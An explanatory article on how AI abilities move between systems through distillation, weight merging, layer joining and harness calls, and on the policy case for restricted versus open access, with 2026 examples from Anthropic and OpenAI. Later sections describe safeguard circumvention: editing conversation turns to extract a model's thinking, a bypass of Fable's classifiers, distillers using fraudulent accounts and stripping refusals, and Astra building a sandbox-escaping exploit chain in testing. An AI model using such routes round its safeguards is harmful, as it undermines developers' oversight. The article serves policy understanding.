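# Integrating a powerful AI model into another AI system: what transfers, how behaviour changes, and the case for restricting access

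## How one model's abilities get into another system

Integrating one artificial intelligence (AI) model into another system means making abilities that the first model learned in training available in a second model or product. Developers often do this. For example, a company may train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large, expensive one, a hobbyist may combine two downloaded models into a third, and a software firm may build a coding assistant that sends hard problems to another developer's model over the internet. The practice has become a policy question because governments and AI companies want some control over who can use the most capable models and for what, and they may lose that control when an ability moves into another system. Some people would therefore restrict access to powerful models, some would let anyone reuse them, and others would allow integration but test the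 resulting systems.

Which of these positions makes sense depends partly on what a builder must obtain to reuse a model and what the model's owner can still do afterwards. Both differ considerably between the four main routes, which are training on the model's outputs, doing arithmetic on its weights, connecting its internal layers to another model's, and calling it as a component. In all four, the source model supplies the abilities, and the receiving system is the model or product that takes them in.

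### What a trained model contains

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weights, applies a few simple fixed functions and outputs the result. These intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples.

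Programmers write the code for a model's multiplications and the order of its layers, but training sets the weights. A language model can answer that 10 plus 22 is 32 without an addition routine written by a programmer, because training has set its weights so that the multiplications make "32" the likely next token for that input. Saying that a model contains a learned algorithm means only that its weights implement some procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and that training produced this procedure.

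An engineer can lift a sorting function out of a conventional program because the programmer put it in one place, named it, and declared its inputs and outputs. A model's weights are not divided up this way. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) took models that other developers had fine-tuned, or trained further on narrower sets of examples such as mathematics problems. They undid a random 90% of the changes fine-tuning had made to the weights, and in some cases 99%, then scaled up the rest to compensate. Performance barely changed, so what fine-tuning had added was not confined to any particular tenth of the changes. But the remaining changes still depended on an intact network. When the researchers deleted just 10% of the complete weights, including the base model's, performance collapsed, in some cases almost to zero.

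An ability has no standard location in a network's weights. Reordering the units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so two weight files can differ at almost every position and still hold the same algorithm. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that in a plain network with L hidden layers of n units each, (n!)^L different arrangements of the weights encode the same function. That is 36 arrangements for two layers of three units, and a number with 2,568 digits for one layer of 1,000 units.

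Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, can trace parts of some computations by observing activations and altering them. However, tracing a computation does not separate it from the network it depends on.

An engineer can copy an ability from one model to another without knowing where in the weights it is stored. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that a model's knowledge can be seen as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, so the model's form can change while the knowledge stays the same. They suggested that people had been slow to see how to do this because they equated the knowledge with the model's particular weight values.

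### Distillation: training on the source model's outputs

In distillation, the source model is the teacher and the receiving model is the student. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, usually discards the bad answers, and trains the student to produce the rest. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a typical small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples, without needing access to o1's internals.

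When the developer has only text, the objective is the same as in ordinary language-model training, with the teacher's answer in the place of a human-written one. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the student assigns to a token, given everything before it. The loss falls as the student comes to find the teacher's answer more probable.

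A teacher that reveals its probabilities offers more. At each position it has a whole distribution over possible next tokens, q, and the student can train to match all of it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at a given prefix c as

loss(c) = −Σₐ q(a | c) log π(a | c) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

The sum runs over every token a in a vocabulary that the two models share. H(q) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are and does not depend on the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.887 in natural logarithms. The teacher's entropy accounts for 0.802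 of that, and training can reduce only the remaining 0.085, by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the developer had only the teacher's text, and the teacher had picked the first token, the loss would have been −log 0.5, or 0.693, and the teacher's probabilities for the other two tokens would not have affected it.

Those views on the also-rans carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues worked with image and speech recognisers, and their example is a handwritten 2. The teacher is nearly certain that the image shows a 2, but it may put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and of a 7 at one in a billion, and for a differently shaped 2 the order may flip. The tiny numbers record which 2s resemble which other digits. They are also too small to influence the loss. So the developer divides all the scores z by a temperature T before converting them into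 probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This takes the T-th root of every ratio between probabilities. At T = 20, a value that Hinton and colleagues used, the million-to-one lead of the 2 over the 3 shrinks to about two to one, and the thousand-to-one gap between the 3 and the 7 shrinks to about 1.4 to one. The student trains at the same temperature and runs at T = 1 after training.

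The experimenters removed every 3 from the student's training images to see what passes through this channel. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had corrected its bias against answering "3". They tuned that correction on the test set, which inflates the figure. Even so, the student could have learned the shape of a 3 only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

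Language models add a difficulty that digit recognisers do not have. A student that trains on its teacher's answers only ever practises continuing good text. In use it must continue its own text, and one wrong step in a proof can take it somewhere no training example went. In the worst case, according to an older result on imitation that Song and Zheng cite in their distillation survey, the cost of such errors grows with the square of the length, so that an answer twice as long can suffer four times the damage. On-policy distillation answers this by letting the student write first. The teacher then scores the student's own text, token by token, and training minimises

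the average, over the student's answers, of Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ q(· | sₜ))

where sₜ is the prompt plus what the student has written so far. The two distributions have also changed places inside the divergence. In the earlier order the student pays for neglecting tokens that the teacher favours; in this one it pays for favouring tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely. There is a version for several teachers as well: *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a routing function that sends each query to the specialist teacher for its subject, so that a single student draws on all of them.

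Restricting access affects distillation methods differently because they need different information from the teacher. The full on-policy objective needs the teacher's log-probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position of every student answer. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses a common shortcut, comparing only the most probable tokens (16 in its experiments). This needs far less information, but a service that returns only text still does not provide it. An owner who withholds probabilities therefore prevents distillation that relies on them, but not training on the model's answers.

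### Merging: arithmetic on weights

Merging needs no outputs from the source model, and in its basic form no training. It does need the weights. The usual starting point is a base model from which several developers have fine-tuned their own specialised versions, and the usual vocabulary comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Subtract the base model's weights from a specialised version's weights, number by number, and the difference is a task vector. It records everything that the fine-tuning changed. Someone who holds several task vectors for one base can add them to it in any proportions. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form:

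merged weights = base weights + Σᵢ λᵢ × (task vector)ᵢ

Each λ is a scaling factor that sets how strongly one specialism enters the mix. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying values on examples held back from training. Developers use a negative λ to weaken a behaviour by subtracting it from the mix.

This example uses two weights to show the arithmetic, although real models have billions. Suppose the base model is (1.0, 2.0) and a specialist fine-tuned from it is (1.4, 1.9), so the specialist's task vector is (0.4, −0.1). A sibling, fine-tuned from the same base for another purpose, has weights (0.8, 2.3). Adding the specialist's task vector at λ = 0.5 adds (0.2, −0.05) to the sibling's weights, so the merged model is (1.0, 2.25). In the general formula, the sibling's own task vector, (−0.2, 0.3), has λ = 1 and the specialist's has λ = 0.5.

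Look at the first weight. The sibling's training had moved it from 1.0 down to 0.8, and the merge has put it back at 1.0, exactly where the base model had it. On that weight the two specialisms have cancelled out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified this kind of clash as one of two main sources of damage in merged models. The other is dilution: a weight that matters greatly to one model and hardly at all to the rest gets averaged towards insignificance. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

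1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes and reset the others to zero. Across eleven task-specific models, keeping the top 20% gave results comparable to keeping everything.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the surviving changes. If the total is positive the merged change will be positive, and if negative, negative.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign. Scale the result by λ and add it to the base.

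Suppose that all the changes in the two-weight example survive trimming. The changes to the first weight are +0.4 and −0.2. The positive change is larger, so the merged change is +0.4 instead of a compromise between the two. The changes to the second weight are −0.1 and +0.3, so the merged change is +0.3. With λ = 1, the merged model has weights (1.4, 2.3). TIES limits interference here by keeping the larger change wherever the two models' changes have opposite signs, and the other model's change is lost.

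Yu and colleagues made their random deletions with a technique called DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It resets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about one change in ten remains, ten times as large, so the expected change to each weight stays the same. Two task vectors treated this way overlap on far fewer weights, and a developer can then combine them by simple addition or by TIES. Ordinary fine-tuning of the sort that Yu and colleagues studied moves most weights by less than 0.002. DARE stops working when the changes reach about 0.03, which can happen in continued pre-training, a much longer second round of training on general text.

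Some developers leave the base model's weights fixed and change its behaviour with an adapter, a small set of added weights. The best-known type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), multiplies two thin tables of weights and adds the product to one of the model's large weight tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for that table holds 131,072, under 1% as many. The product of the thin tables is a task vector for the large one, so the same kind of arithmetic works on adapters. Yadav and colleagues merged adapters of another type by applying TIES to the added weights alone. An adapter's small file makes an ability easy to share, but the adapter is useful only when attached to the base model it was trained for.

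#### Why the models normally share a base

Merging two models by adding their weights number by number requires two lists of the same length and layout, so the models must have the same architecture. Even then, merging models trained separately from different random starting points usually produces nonsense. A network's units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so units in the same position in the two models may do different things.

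Merging two networks by averaging their weights can destroy a function that both networks compute. For example, two networks might each have two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units' results. In network A, the first unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Given an input of −1, both networks output 3. Averaging the weights position by position gives both units an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so the merged network outputs 0 for the same input. The merge fails because it averages units that are in the same position but compute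 different things.

Fine-tuning from a shared base avoids the problem because every descendant inherits the same ordering and largely keeps it. Unit 517 in one version does roughly the job of unit 517 in the next. The descendants also stay close together. Song and Zheng, in their merging survey, describe them as lying in one basin of the loss, a region of weight settings that all perform well, so that a straight line between two of them crosses no bad territory. They also give a bound. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two trained models, then the loss of their average exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most

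(L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L measures how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Models twice as far apart have four times as much room for damage. The bound guarantees little when the distance is large, which is the usual case for models with separate origins.

Averaging two networks normally works only if they share a starting point, but some techniques try to find a reordering of one network's units that matches the other's before averaging. Ilharco and colleagues described such work as promising, though all their own experiments used models with a common starting point. The restriction matters less in practice than it might seem, because many developers start from the same few popular models. At the time of the Ilharco paper, the model-sharing site Hugging Face already held more than 3,000 models fine-tuned from a single version of BERT,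 an early language model from Google.

Yu and colleagues take the small size of fine-tuning's weight changes as a sign that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. This evidence is indirect, since a small change in weights could in principle produce a large change in what a network computes. If they are right, though, a task vector contains less of the ability than its name suggests, and most of what the merged model can do was already in the base model.

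### Joining layers: a trained connection between two models

Merging doesn't work if the source model differs in size or design from the receiving model. A third method leaves both models unchanged and trains a connection between them. The standard early example is CALM (Composition to Augment Language Models), which Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) developed at Google and described in *LLM Augmented LLMs*. They call the receiving model the anchor and the source model the augmenting model, and they freeze both. Earlier work had connected an image-processing network to a language model in a similar way, and CALM extended the idea to pairs of language models.

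Both models process the same text. At every fourth layer of the source model, the system reads off the activations. Since the two models may use lists of different lengths, a learned projection first converts the source model's activations to the anchor's format. A cross-attention layer then decides what to take from them. Attention is the mechanism by which language models pull in information from elsewhere. Here the anchor's activation at each token serves as a query, the system compares it with keys computed from the source model's converted activations, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value comes through. The system adds the result to the anchor's own activation:

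new anchor activation = old anchor activation + cross-attention(projected source activation, old anchor activation)

The sum goes into the anchor's next layer. After the anchor produces a token, the system appends it to both models' inputs and repeats the process. Training adjusts only the projections and the cross-attention layers, using a modest set of examples that require both models' skills at once. Reading activations is not enough for training, because the software must also run errors backwards through the anchor's layers to work out how to adjust the connection. Bansal and colleagues therefore assume access to both models' weights, activations, and forward and backward passes, but not to either model's training data.

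The researchers tested the design on an artificial task that neither model could do alone. They trained a small source model to memorise 25,000 pairs of short strings and numbers. It could replace strings with their numbers 98.1% of the time but could hardly do arithmetic. The anchor could do arithmetic but had not been trained on the strings. They trained the connection on examples covering only a fifth of the strings, then gave the joined system arithmetic problems written in strings, such as the sum of two strings minus a third. It got 84.3% right, against 0.7% for the source model and 0.0% for the anchor. Because the connection had trained on so few of the strings, it cannot simply have stored the answers and must have learned how to query the source model for them. In later experiments on translation and code, replacing the specialised source model with an untrained one of the same size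 removed much of the benefit, although the number of added weights was the same, which also suggests that the joined system uses what the source model has learned.

All of these models were small by the standards of 2026, and the string task divides the work between them about as cleanly as any task could. Even so, the experiment shows that the route works in principle between models of different sizes. The joined system still needs the source model, and running it for every token takes computing power for as long as the system is in use.

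### Calling a model through a harness

The simplest method connects two models without changing either one. A harness is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and instructions, and a developer can write one that calls a second model, the source model, when a task requires it. Following a fixed rule or a request from the receiving model, the harness writes a prompt for part of the task, such as finding a bug, and includes the relevant material. It sends the prompt to the source model, generally through a paid online service. The harness then checks or reformats the reply, runs it if it is code, and adds the result to the receiving model's context as input for the next step. A long task may involve hundreds of these exchanges.

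The models exchange only text, so this method works with models of any architecture, size or origin. However, developers have to work out how to phrase the requests and use the replies. Bansal and colleagues said they joined the models' layers instead because this method takes so much prompt engineering. Current developers seem willing to do that work, since joining layers requires the source model's weights.

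Querying another model through an account adds no abilities to the receiving system's own weights, so if the model's owner closes the account, the system can do only what it could do before. But a developer who keeps the model's answers has the start of a dataset for distillation, which means training another model on them. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), which also reports a Reuters investigation, describes researchers in a cyber-warfare unit of the Chinese military who moved from querying to distillation. They wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, trained a domestic model on the summaries, and designed that model to run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI could have refused the requests for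 summaries, but it cannot switch off the model trained on them.

### What each route requires and what the owner keeps

An owner's remaining control depends mostly on whether the receiving system still needs the owner's machines. Contracts add a little more control. NDTV reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bars customers from training competing systems without permission. Such terms bind the people who accept them, and the owner can enforce them only after detecting a violation. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors its use. But according to Military Times, researchers at a Chinese university with close links to the weapons industry had used a Claude model to generate training data.

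Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so every route is available from the day it is released. The table shows what a builder needs for each route and what control remains after integration.

| Route | What the builder needs | What the source model's owner can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from answers | Text outputs in quantity, which a paid service supplies; no weights | Further access to the service; legal claims under its terms. Nothing inside the finished student |
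| Distillation from probabilities | Token probabilities as well as text, for the full vocabulary or the top few tokens, and normally a shared vocabulary | The same. The owner can also prevent this version beforehand by returning text only |
| Merging whole models | The weights of the source model and its base, and a receiving model with the same architecture and normally the same base | Licence terms. The owner cannot recall, monitor or switch off copies of the weights |
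| Merging or attaching adapters | The adapter file and the weights of the base model it was made for | Licence terms, as with whole models |
| Joining layers | Both models' weights and activations, the means to run them forwards and backwards, and a small training set | Licence terms if the builder holds the weights. If the source model stays on the owner's machines, the owner can shut the joined system down by cutting off the activations |
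| Calling through a harness | An account with a paid service, or a copy of the weights to run privately | With a service: price, volume, monitoring, refusals, the version on offer, and whether access continues. With a private copy: licence terms only |

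## The case for restricting access to powerful models

A developer keeps far more control over a model by selling access to it than by publishing its weights. Advocates of restricted access think this difference should decide how developers release powerful models. They would keep the weights of the most capable models private, offer the models through a controlled service, and reserve the most dangerous functions for users the developer has vetted. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name.

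Someone can hold this view without objecting to integration itself. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects to other companies copying abilities without permission and putting them in systems it does not control.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an earlier case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI until then. But they expected some models in the near future to carry risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and argued that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first. They also wanted developers to assess the risks before any open release, including the risks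 from other people fine-tuning the model.

### The argument and its premises

In its strongest form the argument has five premises, which its supporters usually defend separately:

1. A developer can move an ability into another system for far less than it cost to create.
2. The source model's safeguards do not reliably move with the ability.
3. Tests of the separate parts do not establish how the combined system will behave.
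4. Nobody can recall published weights.
5. Restricting access slows the spread of dangerous abilities enough to justify its costs.

If all five claims are true, releasing a powerful model can put dangerous abilities into systems that nobody has tested or made safe, the developer cannot undo the release, and holding the model back does some good. All five are at least partly empirical. The last also requires a judgement about how much of a downside is worth accepting.

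Anthropic says that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time, and for a fraction of the money, that independent development would take, but it does not say how small the fraction is. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project shows that a distillation dataset can be small, but not how much of the teacher's ability the student gained. Anthropic's claim would be false if students mostly picked up their teachers' style, or if closing the remaining gap in ability took nearly as much data and computing power as training the teacher had. Anthropic sells the models that its rivals copy, so independent measurements should count for more than its own description.

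Anthropic also claims that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". One reason to expect this is that many safeguards are outside the weights. A company may screen requests with separate programs, check who its customers are and monitor their accounts, and a student that trains on the model's answers acquires none of these safeguards. Training does put refusals into the weights, so a student could learn them from examples, but a developer who wants the ability has a strong reason to delete refusals from the training data. Students that regularly refused the same dangerous requests as their teachers, and kept refusing after further training, would be evidence against the premise.

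In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* put the point differently, describing distilled models that companies "have, in practice, released" without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. This is a claim about how those companies behaved, and they could make it false by building good safeguards of their own, regardless of what distillation transfers.

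The joined-layer experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some support to the premise that tests of separate models do not reliably predict what a combination of them can do. A tester who examined the two models separately would have found almost no sign that together they could solve most of the coded arithmetic problems. Low scores on the parts therefore do not guarantee a low score on the whole. The experiment is little help in estimating how often dangerous abilities appear this way, since the researchers designed the task so that each model had half of what it required. The premise would be false if someone found a method that accurately predicted the behaviour of new combinations from tests of their components. Without such a method, people can still test the combined system. A supporter of restriction can answer that once the weights are public, anyone can build a combination in private,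 where no tester will see it.

Developers cannot recall published weights, because other people have copies. Shevlane adds that recipients pass information on, so releasing a model to a chosen group may not keep it within that group. This could change if engineers learned to make weights that stay under the developer's control after release, and several groups have tried. MimosaNet, a method that Shevlane describes, adds weights that do not affect performance until somebody alters the model, at which point its performance changes drastically. Other researchers train a model to work well only when the user supplies a secret key. Shevlane called the effort "an uphill struggle", because the software runs on a machine that the user controls.

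The remaining premise is that restriction works well enough to be worth it. Restriction would give defenders time to fix security flaws with a powerful model before attackers had anything as good. The premise would be false if other developers independently reached the same abilities at about the same time, if distillers still obtained enough through the restricted service, or if the harm to legitimate users who lost access were greater than the harm prevented. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own figure, and it measures data rather than ability. If a distiller can get most of an ability from the remaining data, the cut gives defenders little extra time. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so it wants export controls on chips as well as limits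 on its service.

The claim that copying is cheap is in some tension with the claim that restriction works. If a few thousand answers were enough to copy a dangerous ability, a company selling answers to millions of people could hardly prevent it. The argument for restriction is most convincing if copying is cheap with good access but slow or expensive with poor access. Whether this is the case probably varies by ability.

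### Structured access

Shevlane divides a developer's controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what, and with which functions. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the system or building their own version. He thinks use controls achieve little alone, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model until the restrictions are gone.

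Some use controls are in the software, such as a filter on the model's replies, and others are procedures. Suppose a developer does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could try to remove medical text from the training data, but that would be crude and laborious. It could instead ask customers what they intend to do and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool, which would leave the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

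Shevlane's main argument for keeping the model on the developer's machines starts from the fact that a weight file is both information and a tool. A developer who controls only the information has to decide how much to disclose. Shevlane thinks no amount is right, because users will either be unable to run the model or be able to do whatever they like with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code that produces text, so users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which removed the restriction entirely. Developers can avoid this choice by letting people use the model remotely. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for dangerous sequences, so that customers get their DNA without getting the machine.

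A cloud service also lets the developer make distinctions that would be difficult to train into a model. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way, it treated uses such as extracting keywords as generally safe, prohibited others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could monitor customers, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. It could also approve a narrow product, such as a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, while refusing an open-ended one.

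Restricting access doesn't require complete secrecy. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send the developer a program for examining the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Customers could propose fine-tuning, which the developer would vet and carry out. He leaves open how much researchers can learn before they know enough to rebuild the model.

He concedes that some systems, such as the software in a self-driving car, have to run locally because they cannot count on an internet connection. He also concedes that a cloud service is expensive to run, perhaps too expensive for a university laboratory, so he proposes a shared host that would hold many developers' models and set standard access rules. Monitoring also has to be reconciled with users' privacy. The safeguard he mentions against copying by distillation is a quota on each user's queries.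 That works only if the developer can tell users apart, and Anthropic has since reported distillers who used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

He gives most space to the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the decisions and may be accountable to nobody for them. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume. It lets each user use a model but gives them no say in how others use it, and people who already have authority, data and money may benefit most. An employee, for example, cannot use an AI surveillance system on their boss. This is a fair point against treating open release as democratic by definition, but it does less to answer the original objection, because companies will keep setting the rules until an outside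 body does.

### Graded access in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a public version of their most capable technology and reserve some of its functions for vetted customers, though they divide public from restricted access in different ways.

#### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and provided Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic first supplied Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and said it intended to widen access later. The company kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2, the latter released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow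 Anthropic to offer the model to everyone.

Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that pick out risky requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points) and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). An older model answers the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic has narrowed the restrictions over time. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes version 5.1 as the first Fable that customers could use to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In early testing, version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as strong.

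An organisation that wants the blocked functions must apply for Mythos. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. For version 5.1, the company said that biologists in the programme would get safeguards suited to professional research, while all other safeguards would stay in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the company keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic says it restricts access because people could misuse the model's abilities to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. It says it developed Fable to release the model's other abilities more widely.

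Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos without joining either programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Like the mathematics chatbot in Shevlane's account, Claude Security puts a powerful model inside a product that does one kind of job.

Fable is the version that distillers can most easily reach, so Anthropic has also added controls on copying. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 rerouted certain distillation requests to Opus 4.8. With version 5.1, Anthropic blocked new API accounts from using a publicly known method of extracting Claude's thinking, which involved editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of that thinking. Rerouting keeps Fable's answers on exploits and biology out of a distiller's dataset, but its answers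 on general coding and reasoning remain available to anyone who gets past the account checks.

*Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* (news.at) reports that researchers found a way round the safeguards in June, shortly after the launch, and that the US government imposed export controls on both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The episode supports keeping weights private, because Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models or repaired their safeguards if the weights had been published. But it also shows how much depends on the classifiers. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a customer who gets past Fable's safeguards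 may have much of what the verification programmes protect.

Restricting Mythos alone would also leave some of this ability unrestricted. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary range, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, more than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore also vets customers for advanced cyber functions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

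#### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts models by the harm they could do. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. In one assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

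OpenAI released Astra anyway, but restricted access to that ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a launch that began with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. At launch, ordinary users could have the model review code for security but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of its programme for vetted security customers. The public version also refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

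OpenAI says it restricts access because it wants to help firms prevent attacks without helping attackers. It also warns that the model might take harmful actions nobody asked for. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, and OpenAI relies on training and monitoring instead. Astra also doesn't refuse every forbidden request. In a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up the refusals with further classifiers and account checks, and admits that at launch the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intends. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This doesn't make its safety reason false, but OpenAI is deciding who counts as a trusted defender while also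 looking for defenders to sell to.

In November OpenAI added a separate model for this work, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because in the wrong hands it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. These customers belong to Daybreak Red, a tier for specialists who attack systems to test them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays OpenAI's statement that the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Some of OpenAI's strongest cyber ability is therefore in a model the public cannot use, and a user who tricks Astra into answering gets a weaker tool than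 Red customers have. At Anthropic, by contrast, the public and restricted versions differ only in their safeguards.

GPT-6 Cyber is also the clearest example of what defenders might do with a head start. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated them high-severity and began releasing fixes. The usefulness of a head start depends on how long it lasts and which defenders get it. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

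## The case for open weights and free reuse

Programmers usually download other people's code, alter it and build on it, and supporters of open weights want developers to be able to reuse AI models in the same way. On this view, distillation, merging and adapters are ordinary engineering, and a developer who publishes weights saves everyone else the cost of training from scratch. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Llama 2, a family of models whose weights Meta published, would have cost about $6 million in computing at February 2024 prices. A hospital that downloads such a model can fine-tune it on patient records without sending the records to another company.

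Closed developers can use their customers' conversations to improve their models, but the developer of a downloaded model normally never sees how people talk to it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that merging models could offset some of this advantage by letting developers combine the improvements that different users have made.

Outside researchers need weights to find some kinds of fault. They can't trace a computation through a network's layers if they see only its answers, and they can't repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has retired. Safety filters interfere with other research, such as simulating how people behave online, including how they insult each other. Shevlane's proposal that developers run outsiders' experiments for them would help with some of this, but developers would still choose which experiments to run. Even with the weights, researchers need the training data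 to find out whether it caused a model's bias, and developers of open-weight models often don't publish that data.

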